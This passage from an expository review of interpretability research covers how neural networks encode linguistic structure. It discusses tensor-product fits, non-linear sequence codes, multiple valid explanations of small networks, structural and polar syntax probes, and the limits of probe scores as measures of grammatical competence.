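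The flexibility of the formulas does not fully explain these fits. A scheme that defines a letter's role by its two neighbours has 729 roles, yet it fit worse than a scheme with 21 roles based on the letter's position from both ends. But a good fit does not prove that the network uses every distinction in the scheme. A letter's position from both ends includes its position from the left, so the 21-role scheme would also fit a network that tracks only position from the left. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that many rival ways of binding fillers to roles are special cases of their formula. The test can confirm that a network binds symbols to positions, but it cannot determine which positions the network uses or what kind of binding.

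### Sequences stored by magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues found networks that keep a sequence in order without giving each position its own directions in the hidden state. They trained recurrent networks with 48 to 1,024 neurons to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30. All learned the task, and the smallest repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

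They first hypothesized that each position has its own linear subspace. To test this, they searched for a rotation of the hidden state after which every coordinate belongs to at most one position. If the hypothesis holds, copying the coordinates for position three from another sequence's state should change only the third symbol of the output. They then repeated the test with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. The table gives the share of edits that produced exactly the intended sequence.

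| Neurons | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per symbol | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| One subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Magnitude | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The last row tests a different idea, which resembles decimal notation. The number 2.17 stores the sequence 2, 1, 7 by giving each digit its own order of magnitude. Adding 4 × 0.1 changes the second digit from 1 to 5. The smallest networks likewise give each symbol one vector and scale it by an amount that depends on the symbol's position. Csordás and colleagues got the idea from the networks' gates, which control how much of each new input enters the hidden state. In a small network, all the gates close gradually and together, while in a large one, the gates for different groups of neurons close at different times.

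Under such a code, every direction picks up all the symbols at different strengths, so no direction isolates the second symbol. The same search succeeded on equally small control networks that did not receive their own output as input, so the linear edits do not seem to have failed because the search was weak.

This is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature has its own direction or subspace. It is not clearly a counterexample to tensor products, because the decimal code is still a sum of fillers times roles, with plain numbers such as 1, 0.1 and 0.01 as the roles. Smolensky's exact unbinding needs linearly independent roles, and two or more numbers are never linearly independent. A linear operation therefore cannot separate the symbols, although a non-linear decoder can. In the largest networks, both kinds of edit worked, so two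 different descriptions of the same network passed much the same test.

### Three methods from one fitted representation

Researchers usually treat probes, sparse autoencoders and patching as separate tools. Zhang and McCoy argue that all three work because hidden states have the structure of a tensor product. If so, researchers should be able to fit one tensor product to a model and calculate all three tools from it, instead of training or running each separately.

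They first repeated the digit experiments with sequences of exactly six symbols from a set of 20. Three kinds of recurrent network learned either to copy or to reverse the sequences, six conditions in all. Substitution accuracy averaged 99.97%, and R², the share of the variation in the hidden states that the formula reproduces, averaged 0.94. One reversing network had an R² of only 0.83 but a substitution accuracy of 100%, so its decoder evidently did not need the variation that the formula missed.

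The natural-language test used 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The fillers were the three content words, and their roles were subject, verb and object. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector. It was between 0.64 and 0.74 for three large language models, where the fitted vector was the last layer's hidden state at the full stop. There was no decoder for these vectors, so the sentence results lack the stricter test of substitution.

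Probing for the subject takes three steps. Let $h$ be the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ the parameters of the fitted formula's output map, and $u$ the vector that unbinds the subject.

1. Undo the output map to estimate the tensor product: $\mathrm{vec}(\hat{T}) = W^{+}(h - b)$, where $W^{+}$ is an approximate inverse of $W$.
2. Unbind the subject: $\hat{f} = \hat{T}u$.
3. Take the dot product of $\hat{f}$ with the vector of each occupation, and choose the highest.

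Since every step before the final choice is linear, the steps combine into a single set of weights, giving a calculated probe of the same form as an ordinary trained one. On EmbeddingGemma, an embedding model, the calculated probe identified every subject and the trained probe identified 99.8%. On ModernBERT, another embedding model, the calculated probe identified 89.6% and the trained probe 99.3%. The two kinds of probe tended to fail in the same places. In the reversing GRU, a recurrent network with gates, the trained probe identified the first digit in 58.7% of sequences and the calculated probe in 57.3%. The network reversed every sequence correctly, so a probe can miss information that the network uses.

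The first step is the least secure. In the digit experiments, $W$ compresses 4,096 numbers into 256, so it has no true inverse. Zhang and McCoy used a standard correction, tuned on examples with known fillers and roles, and said they had no principled explanation for why it works.

For the sparse autoencoder, they calculated one feature for each pairing of a word with a role, such as "actor as subject", 159 in all. Each feature's value measures how strongly the estimated tensor product contains that pairing. Across the six models, these autoencoders reproduced the hidden states with an average R² of 0.96, slightly below that of trained autoencoders. Their feature quality, the chance that a feature is stronger in a sentence with its pairing than in one without it, ranged from 94.9% to nearly 100%. Ordinary autoencoders, which learn their features without labels, scored between 72.5% and 97.9%.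 Autoencoders trained on the labels are a fairer comparison, and they scored 97.3% or more.

Patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Zhang and McCoy used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which the model should complete with "linguist", and paired each with a prompt about an actor. One can also calculate the state, instead of copying it from the other run, by exchanging "actor as subject" for "linguist as subject" in the formula. Zhang and McCoy compared the effects of the two methods at every layer and token position of three language models, and the correlation was above 0.999 in each.

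Zhang and McCoy also tested whether the formula builds its pairings from reusable parts. They fitted it to sequences that left out certain pairings, such as the symbol 7 in second place, and then tested it on sequences that contained them. Substitution accuracy averaged 94%, against nearly 100% on familiar pairings. If the network stored "7 in second place" as an unrelated item, the fit would have had no basis for predicting its vector. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this reasoning on networks whose codes they had designed, where fits extended to new pairings only when the code was systematic. These results are some of the best evidence against the view that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised, in which "Mary-subject" and "Mary-object" share nothing.

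### Grammatical roles or word positions

Zhang and McCoy's sentences all follow one template, so the roles they call subject and object might equally be "second word" and "sixth word". They specified the roles by hand and left syntax trees to future work, so their results show that models bind words to positions in a sentence, but not that these positions are grammatical roles.

McCoy and colleagues tested this directly in 2026 with sentences of varied syntax, including passives, subordinate clauses and pairs of joined clauses. They trained a decoder to reconstruct each sentence from a language model's hidden state at the full stop, then gave the decoder the formula's vectors instead. In all seven models, positions counted from both ends clearly outperformed syntactic roles, which they defined by a word's path to the root of the dependency tree. At least at the full stop, the models seem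 to record mainly word order.

The decoder did better with the formula's vectors than with the real hidden states. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96% of the sentences from the formula's vectors and 71% from the model's own. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic code but implements it imprecisely. That is plausible, but the formula computes its vectors from the correct words, so it may also strengthen information that is very weak in the real hidden states.

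Grammar is easier to find when the task requires it. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-OSS-20b to turn active sentences into passives, statements into questions and past tense into present, and also gave it problems in arithmetic, logic and code. This time they replaced the hidden states of the problem's own tokens at every layer. The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object". With these roles, the model stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy on all six tasks.

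They could also edit a sentence's structure. Subtracting "polite as object adjective" from the hidden states and adding "polite as subject adjective" usually made the model respond as if the adjective had moved. When they moved a whole relative clause from a singular object to a plural subject, the verb inside the clause became plural in the output, and such edits succeeded in 95.8% of cases. In another test, on passives and tense, edits that respected sentence structure succeeded, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. Although the sentences came from a small artificial grammar, they provide much stronger evidence for grammatical roles than the fixed template did.

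### Every explanation of a tiny network

In all these experiments, researchers tested a few hypotheses and kept the one that fitted best. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many other explanations would have passed the same tests. They chose networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation.

Their main example is XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. If one input records whether the subject is plural and the other whether the verb is plural, XOR outputs 1 when the two don't agree. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the function perfectly.

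Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit separately and found 85 that computed XOR without error. They then tried to label each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent sets of labels, or 45,543 interpretations in total across the 85 circuits.

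There are so many possible labels because a neuron's activation is a real number, and turning it into 0 or 1 requires a cut-off. In a second XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list two cut-offs for the same neuron in one circuit.

| Inputs | Activation | Value with cut-off 0.777 | Value with cut-off 0.987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one is 1 | high | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | low | 0 | 0 |

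The neuron means "not both" under the lower cut-off and "exactly one", which is already the final answer, under the higher one. Each label belongs to a consistent interpretation of the whole circuit, and the network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either.

The other common strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry out its steps. Researchers test a match causally by copying the activations of those neurons from one run into another and checking that the output changes exactly as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms on the first network and found 159 ways of matching them to its neurons with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

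This test does rule out some explanations. Of the 56 formulas for XOR listed for the second network, only four matched. Two of those four are closely related. One amounts to "not both, and at least one" and the other to "not (both or neither)", and their intermediate steps are each other's negations. The counts therefore exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, but there is a real difference between reading the same neuron as "not both" and reading it as "exactly one", because the two readings place the end of the computation at different points in the network.

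Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches to an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models perform many tasks with the same neurons, so they may have fewer explanations than their size suggests, but nobody has shown that they have only one.

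### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation of a network needs to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does, and several explanations can meet that standard. Similarly, in physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Those who insist on a single explanation need stricter criteria. In these experiments, choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states, including those in parts of the network it would otherwise leave out, or to pass several kinds of test.

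The pragmatic standard is reasonable for an engineer, since it matters little which of two explanations is true if both identify an edit that corrects an error. But the edit also has to work on untested sentences. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so explanations that agree on all four can't make different predictions later. Explanations of a language model can agree on every sentence tested and still differ on new ones. For example, "subject" and "second word" make the same predictions if the subject always comes second, and only more varied sentences can distinguish them. Testing new sentences and unfamiliar pairings of words with roles is therefore more informative than fitting the old sentences more closely.

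The pragmatic standard is less helpful for deciding whether hidden states contain linguistic structure, because that question is about which explanation is right. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to make progress without choosing an explanation. They test whether two networks share an algorithm by checking whether one network's hidden states are as easy to convert linearly into the other's as into those of its own variants.

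To calibrate a test of whether two networks use the same algorithm, researchers wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and produced 100 transformers for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high on a scale from 0 to 1. The four algorithms that sort the list averaged 0.43 when compared with one another, and 0.01 when compared with the two that count. If the test also proves reliable for language models, researchers could study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that shares its algorithm. They would still have to find out whether that algorithm works with grammatical subjects and objects or with positions in a string.

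## Predicting linguistic labels and trees from hidden states

When a large network processes ordinary text, nobody knows in advance which algorithm to look for. But researchers have large collections of such text in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech and the links between words. They can test whether a simple program, called a probe, can predict these labels from the network's hidden states.

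### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a translation encoder distinguishes singular from plural nouns. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the translation network and freeze its weights, so that nothing in the later steps can teach it grammar.
2. Run sentences with labelled nouns through the encoder and save each noun's hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer.
3. Train a small classifier to predict the labels from the saved states. The simplest kind learns a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and predicts "plural" if $w \cdot h + b$ is above zero.
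4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new sentences.
5. Compare this with the accuracy of a method that has no access to the hidden states.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the weights (−0.71, 0.71) recovered "plural" from the rotated word vectors. With $b = -0.5$, they form a probe of this kind. A real probe has to learn its weights from examples. Most disputes about probing come from this step, because a flexible classifier might learn the grammar by itself.

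The comparison in the last step matters because many labels are easy to guess. Most English words usually belong to one part of speech, so giving every word its most frequent label can reach 90% accuracy. A part-of-speech probe with 91% accuracy may therefore be only one percentage point better than this baseline.

### What translation encoders contain at each layer

In an early study of this kind, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) used the hidden states of a translation encoder to predict syntactic properties of English source sentences, such as whether they were active or passive. They found both local and sentence-wide syntactic information, with different kinds in different layers.

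In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) extended this approach to several languages and to word structure and meaning. They probed recurrent encoders with up to four layers. Each layer produced 500 numbers per word in each direction, so a word's states from all four layers contained 4,000 numbers. The table compares their linear probes with always choosing the most frequent label.

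| Predicted property | Language | Most frequent label | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 90.1% | 95.8% |
| Part of speech | German | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Full morphological tag | German | 68.3% | 80.5% |
| Full morphological tag | Czech | 70.4% | 85.2% |
| Type of syntactic relation | English | 67.1% | 93.4% |
| Type of syntactic relation | German | 69.0% | 91.5% |
| Type of semantic relation | English | 57.3% | 81.5% |
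| Type of semantic relation | Czech | 63.1% | 87.8% |

A full morphological tag combines properties such as case, number, gender and tense, and the German data had 509 tags. Semantic relations include who performs an action and who is affected by it. The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for these relations than its table, about 80% for English and 85% for Czech, but both are far above the baseline.

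The translation encoders made some information in a sentence more accessible than other information. Belinkov and colleagues trained a network specifically to label German morphology, and it labeled 92.7% of words correctly. A linear probe on that network's hidden states reached 89.6%, nine points higher than a linear probe on the translation encoder.

Morphology was easiest to predict from the first layer, and accuracy mostly declined in the layers above it. For syntactic relations, accuracy instead rose in the higher layers, peaking at the fourth layer in every encoder except the French one, where it peaked at the third. The upper layers helped most with relations that tend to span many words. For some types, such as subordinate clauses and items in a list, accuracy rose by up to 20 to 25 points between the first layer and the fourth. As the distance between the two related words grew,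 accuracy fell by up to 25% in the lower layers but by less than 5% in the top layer.

The evidence that meaning is concentrated in the upper layers is weaker. In one test, a probe predicted a word's semantic class, such as "person" or "place", from an English-to-Arabic encoder. Its accuracy was 81.9% with the word embeddings, 87.9% with the first layer and 88.3% with the fourth. The difference between the first and fourth layers is statistically significant but tiny. In tests of both morphology and syntax, a probe using all the layers together also did better than a probe on any single layer. The layers therefore differ in which information they encode best, but none is a separate module for one level of grammar.

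Two comparisons suggest that these results come from learning to translate. In untrained networks with random weights, the first layer predicted syntactic relations better than the embeddings did, but accuracy fell sharply in higher layers. Belinkov and colleagues also trained networks to copy English sentences. These networks copied almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6 in one test, but their fourth layer predicted syntactic relations with only about 80% accuracy, compared with 88% for translation networks. Unlike copying, translating a word often requires knowing its role in the sentence.

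The rule for combining the states of a word's tokens also affected the results. For German words split into several tokens, using the last token's state gave 78.5% on morphological tags, while averaging the states gave 76.3%. Most later work on syntax trees nevertheless uses averages.

Language models show a somewhat different pattern. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models, excluding encoder-decoder translation systems. Of the 56 probing studies that reported where syntax was easiest to find, more found it in the middle layers than in any others. A likely reason is that a language model's last layers prepare the prediction of the next word, while a translation encoder passes its states to a decoder that makes the predictions.

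### Recovering a whole tree from distances

Belinkov and colleagues gave their syntactic probes pairs of linked words, so the probes had to predict only the type of link. Finding the links is a large part of analysing a sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover all the links in a sentence.

Their method relies on distances. In a dependency tree, the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so words at distance 1 are linked directly, and a full list of distances determines the tree apart from the direction of each link. Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix $B$ that makes the squared distances between hidden states match the distances in the tree:

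$$d_B(i, j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2$$

The matrix $B$ lets the probe filter out information in the hidden states that is unrelated to tree distance. Training adjusts $B$ to reduce the difference between $d_B(i, j)$ and the correct tree distance, averaged over all pairs of words in each training sentence.

Take "the cat chases the mouse" and leave out the articles for the moment. *Cat* and *mouse* are each one link from *chases* and two links from each other. Suppose $B$ places the verb at (0, 0), the subject at (1, 0) and the object at (0, 1). The squared distances are then

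$$d(\text{cat}, \text{chases}) = 1^2 = 1 \qquad d(\text{mouse}, \text{chases}) = 1^2 = 1 \qquad d(\text{cat}, \text{mouse}) = 1^2 + 1^2 = 2$$

which are exactly the distances in the tree.

Unsquared distances would fail for any verb with three dependents. Each dependent would have to be 1 away from the verb and 2 away from the other two. Two points at distance 1 from the verb can be 2 apart only if they are on opposite sides of it, and three points cannot all be opposite one another. Squared distances always work because each link in the tree can have its own axis, perpendicular to all the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, two words $k$ links apart then have a squared distance of $k$. For example, the article in "the cat" could be at (1, 0, 1). Its squared distance from *mouse*, now at (0, 1, 0), is 3, which matches the three links between them.

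To turn the distances into a tree, a program joins the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and continues until all words are connected, skipping any link that would close a loop. In the example, it joins *chases* to *cat* and to *mouse* and leaves out the longer link between the two nouns. The score is the share of correct links that the program finds, regardless of their direction.

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's account of the work, gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", which contains the misleading string "the store was out of food". In the sentence's tree, *chef* is one link from *was* and *store* is four links away. Hewitt and Manning tested their method on two early language models, ELMo and BERT. Oliver's Notes, an online summary, reports that the method recovered 79.8% of links from the seventh layer of the smaller BERT model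 and 82.5% from the fifteenth layer of the larger one.

These scores depend on the training objective as well as the hidden states. Other researchers gave a simple parser the same number of adjustable weights as the structural probe but trained it to find links instead of matching distances. On the English states of a multilingual BERT, the parser recovered 11.1 percentage points more of the links, although the structural probe predicted distances better. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that the hidden states lack a fifth of the tree.

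### Adding the direction and type of a relation

Swapping the two nouns gives "the mouse chases the cat". *Mouse* moves to (1, 0), the position of the subject, and *cat* moves to (0, 1). All three distances stay the same, so one cannot tell from the distances alone which animal does the chasing.

Hewitt and Manning used a second probe to predict a word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The probe estimates depth as the squared length of the vector $Bh_i$. It can show that *chases* is the root and that both nouns depend on it, but not which noun is the subject, since both have a depth of 1.

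The missing information could lie in the directions between the words. In the example, going from the verb to the subject means moving along (1, 0), and going from the verb to the object means moving along (0, 1). The polar probe of Diego-Simón and colleagues looks for a matrix under which this holds throughout the language. It keeps the structural probe's objective and adds a second one, with ten times the weight. For two links $s$ and $s'$, each the difference between the states of two linked words, the second objective penalises

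$$\big(\cos(Bs, Bs') - t\big)^2$$

where $t$ is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they do not. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so training pushes all subject links towards one direction and all object links towards another.

To label a new link, the probe compares its direction with the average direction of each type. Suppose the link from *chases* to a noun is (0.9, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.98 with the subject direction and 0.22 with the object direction, so the probe labels the noun as the subject. In reverse, from the noun to *chases*, the link is (−0.9, −0.2), and its cosine with the subject direction is −0.98. The size of the cosine indicates the type of relation, and the sign indicates which word depends on the other.

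Diego-Simón and colleagues measured how well the directions of links separated the link types. Their score is the probability that two links of the same type are more similar in direction than two links of different types, so directions unrelated to type would score 50%.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Polar probe | 95% |
| Hidden states without a probe | 80% |
| Structural probe | 74% |
| Polar probe on a network with random weights | 50% |

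The unmodified hidden states did fairly well, probably because nouns are near other nouns and verbs near other verbs, which is a clue to the relation. The last row shows that the probe could not create the pattern by itself when the network had learned nothing.

A harder test required the correct link, direction and type. Using hidden states from layer 16, the polar probe got all three right for 70.2% of links with BERT-large, 62.9% with Llama-2-7B and 60.6% with Mistral-7B. The last two are language models with seven billion weights that process text only from left to right. With Llama, the structural probe did far worse on this test, although it was as good as the polar probe at finding links without labels. The polar probe worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the hidden states have. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) applies the method to semantic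 structures.

These results are strong evidence that the hidden states distinguish subjects from objects in a simple and consistent way. In ordinary English, however, directions that encoded only word order would also separate most subjects from most objects.

### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so *cat* might always be a 2 and *dog* a 7. No network could have learned these labels from text, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

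Suppose one probe gets 97% of parts of speech and 92% of the random labels right, while another gets 96% and 70%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 5 points, compared with 26 for the second, so the second result is better evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes of ELMo were not selective. They also found that probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but probes on the second layer were much more selective. The ranking of layers can therefore depend on whether they are compared by accuracy or selectivity.

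Morphology is easiest to predict from the first layer of a translation encoder, but this may be partly because probes can memorise words. The lowest layers are closest to the word embeddings, so they probably make individual words easiest to recognise and memorise. Memorisation cannot explain the whole result, however, because a probe that had only memorised each word's usual label would do no better than a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label. Belinkov and colleagues' probes did much better than that baseline.

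Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the preference for simple probes. If the aim is to measure how much information hidden states contain about grammar, they argued, one should use the most accurate probe available, because a weak probe only underestimates it. But this measure has an odd consequence. Let $S$ be the sentence, $R$ its hidden states and $T$ its grammatical labels. The network computes $R$ from $S$ alone, so $R$ cannot contain more information about the labels than the sentence does:

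$$I(T; R) \le I(T; S)$$

If the text can be recovered from the hidden states, the states contain as much information about its grammar as the text itself. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the text can be recovered in nearly all ordinary language models. A perfect probe would therefore find the same amount of grammatical information in a trained network, an untrained one and the written sentence. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with simple word vectors that ignore context and found that the gain from BERT was small.

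The usual reply is that probing measures how easily a label can be extracted, not whether the information is present. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this ease by the number of bits needed to send the labels. Suppose two people have the hidden states of 1,000 nouns, but only the first knows which nouns are plural. Without using the states, the first person must send the second 1,000 bits, one for each noun. But they can instead train identical probes on the labels sent so far and use them to predict the next ones. If the probes give the correct label a probability of $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

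Suppose with one set of hidden states the probe needs 100 examples, and after that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.95. Sending each remaining label then takes about 0.074 bits, so the total is 100 + 900 × 0.074, or about 167 bits. With another set of states, the probe needs 800 examples to reach the same level, and the total is about 815 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first set of states makes grammatical number much easier to learn. Voita and Titov found that this measure was more stable than accuracy when they changed the design of the probe.

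Measuring description length is a reasonably good answer to Pimentel and colleagues' objection, because it can distinguish between networks that contain equal amounts of information. But it only measures how easily a particular family of probes can extract that information. Linear probes are a sensible choice because a single layer of the network could perform the same operation, but a linear probe can succeed even if no layer actually performs it.

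Another limitation is that a successful probe might depend on a tiny part of the hidden state. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses an "encoding probe", which reconstructs a model's representations from a set of properties instead of decoding labels from the representations. This can indicate how much of the hidden state those properties explain.

### Nonsense words and intervening nouns

A tree probe may also use meaning as a shortcut. Anyone who knows the words *cat*, *chase* and *mouse* can guess how they are related without looking at the grammar. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by replacing the content words with invented ones that kept plausible endings, as in "the blick florps the daxes". They trained two kinds of probe on the hidden states of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for normal text, then tested them on the altered sentences. Both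 kinds did worse with every model, and one lost 15.4 percentage points on average. In most cases they still beat the baselines, so the probes had relied on meaning considerably but not entirely. Some of the loss may also come from the models, which were not trained on the invented words.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, investigated which sentences cause errors. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using about 11,800 annotated sentences from the web. Besides ordinary text, they tested 80,000 sentences generated from grammars that let them vary one property at a time:

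| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
| Clauses inside clauses | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Clauses after clauses | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

Distance between the words had the largest effect. In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's. Depth in the tree also mattered. On very deep links in ordinary text, the probes did little better than the raw hidden states alone. When clauses followed one another, keeping the distance between each subject and its verb the same, accuracy fell as the tree got deeper, though it was higher on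 the last clause than on the middle ones.

The probes did better on the inner clauses of nested sentences, even though these are deeper in the tree, so the distance between subject and verb mattered more than depth. The innermost clause, "the fox protects", is the deepest, but its subject and verb are next to each other. *Mouse* and *moves* are at the top of the tree but eight words apart.

A single intervening noun often caused errors. In a sentence such as "the mouse by the cat moves", the probe tended to link *moves* to *cat*, either alone or along with *mouse*, and incorrect analyses outnumbered correct ones. It made more errors when the nouns were both singular or both plural, and still more when the verb had the wrong form. The effect was somewhat smaller for BERT-large, which uses context from both directions.

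People also sometimes attach a verb to a nearby noun, but Diego-Simón and colleagues consider the resemblance superficial, because people rarely misread such simple sentences. Earlier studies had found that a noun between the subject and the verb makes a language model more confident of the correct verb form if that noun has the same number as the subject. The probe did worse on these sentences, which suggests that some of the errors come from the probe rather than the hidden states.

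Diego-Simón and colleagues mention several possible causes of the probe's low scores on long-distance links. Most links in the training sentences connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour them. The model may encode trees non-linearly, which would distort anything a linear probe recovers. Or the model may not represent the full tree. The researchers recommend training a probe on many long-distance links, which would test the first explanation. Until someone does, the low scores are weak evidence that the models don't represent these links.

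A word's predictability, measured as surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the word in its context), had little or no effect. The researchers took this to suggest that probes should perform better on nonsensical sentences than on long or deep ones. This seems to conflict with Maudslay and Cotterell's findings, but they tested invented words, which lack the familiar embeddings that unexpected real words have.

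*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) suggests that how well structural probes recover a syntactic relation depends partly on the words it connects. It broke down probe results by type of relation in five models ranging from BERT-base to GPT-J-6B. The probes did worse on some relations, especially those whose head words (the words that other words depend on) had more diverse embeddings. If the models represented a relation fully abstractly, it should make no difference which words it connects. The pattern was similar in all five models, so it is unlikely to be specific to one architecture.

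### The grammar behind the labels

Probes are trained on linguistic annotations, and linguists do not all annotate sentences the same way. Most of the trees in these experiments follow Universal Dependencies, an annotation standard designed to work across languages. In "the cat sleeps in the garden", Universal Dependencies links *sleeps* directly to *garden* and makes *in* depend on *garden*. Other schemes link *sleeps* to *in*, and *in* to *garden*. The distance between *sleeps* and *garden* is therefore 1 in Universal Dependencies and 2 in these other schemes.

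In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained probes to predict Universal Dependencies trees and Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies trees from BERT and ELMo models of 13 languages. The probes generally did better with Universal Dependencies, but the size of the advantage was related to differences in tree shape. The advantage may therefore partly reflect which trees are easier for a probe to predict, rather than which analysis the models use.

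A probe can also pick up distinctions that are missing from its training labels. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, compared three kinds of question:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, Universal Dependencies puts a single link between the second verb (*eat* or *ate*) and its subject (*him* or *he*). If the structural probe measured only distance in these trees, the two words should be equally far apart in all three. Chen and Chin trained probes on the hidden states of 13 language models for ordinary annotated text, then measured this distance in 1,000 sets of questions. Compared with the first question, the distance was larger in the second and smaller in the third, in most layers of all 13 models. The differences were modest, roughly 0.1 to 0.3, compared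 with typical distances of 2 to 3.

The extra word *to* could explain the increase in the second question, but word order cannot explain the decrease in the third, where the two words are next to each other, as in the first. The choice of main verb does not explain the pattern either. Chen and Chin repeated the comparison using *expect* in both questions, "What did she expect he ate?" and "What did she expect him to eat?", and the distance was again larger in the second.

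They link the result to phase theory, a part of Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. In their analysis, a phase boundary separates the pronoun from the verb in both "he ate" and "him to eat". A larger phase contains both words of "he ate", but no larger phase inside the question encloses just the clause "him to eat". Phase theory is about grammatical operations and makes no predictions about vectors, so to derive the result Chen and Chin had to assume that words in the same phase have more similar hidden states, and that in "he ate" this effect is stronger than that of the boundary. They describe this as one possible account.

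Agreement is a simpler possible explanation, since only "he ate" pairs a subject with a tensed verb. To rule this out, the researchers replaced the hidden state of the main verb with that of a verb from the other kind of question, leaving the text unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, all the measured distances moved in the predicted direction. The experiment is good evidence that hidden states contain more syntax than Universal Dependencies describes, and weaker evidence that this extra structure consists of phases. A high score on Universal Dependencies trees therefore does not show that a model encodes that grammar, because the trees may only overlap with the structure it does encode.

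### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If probes measure how well a model has learned syntax, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to eight billion weights. They trained three kinds of tree probe on each model, then tested the model's grammar with BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. Each pair has one acceptable sentence and one unacceptable one, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

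None of the three probes predicted a model's overall accuracy. The best accounted for only about 5% of the differences between models, which was not statistically significant. The probes didn't predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement either, although agreement seems to depend directly on finding the subject. Two of the probes predicted how well models matched words like *themselves* to the right noun. But a control probe, which Agarwal and colleagues had trained to predict similarities between word meanings, also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which should be unrelated. With so many grammatical tests, some correlations like these will arise by chance.

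They then checked individual sentences from the hardest tests to see whether the probe had found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, and whether the model had preferred the acceptable sentence. The two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases.

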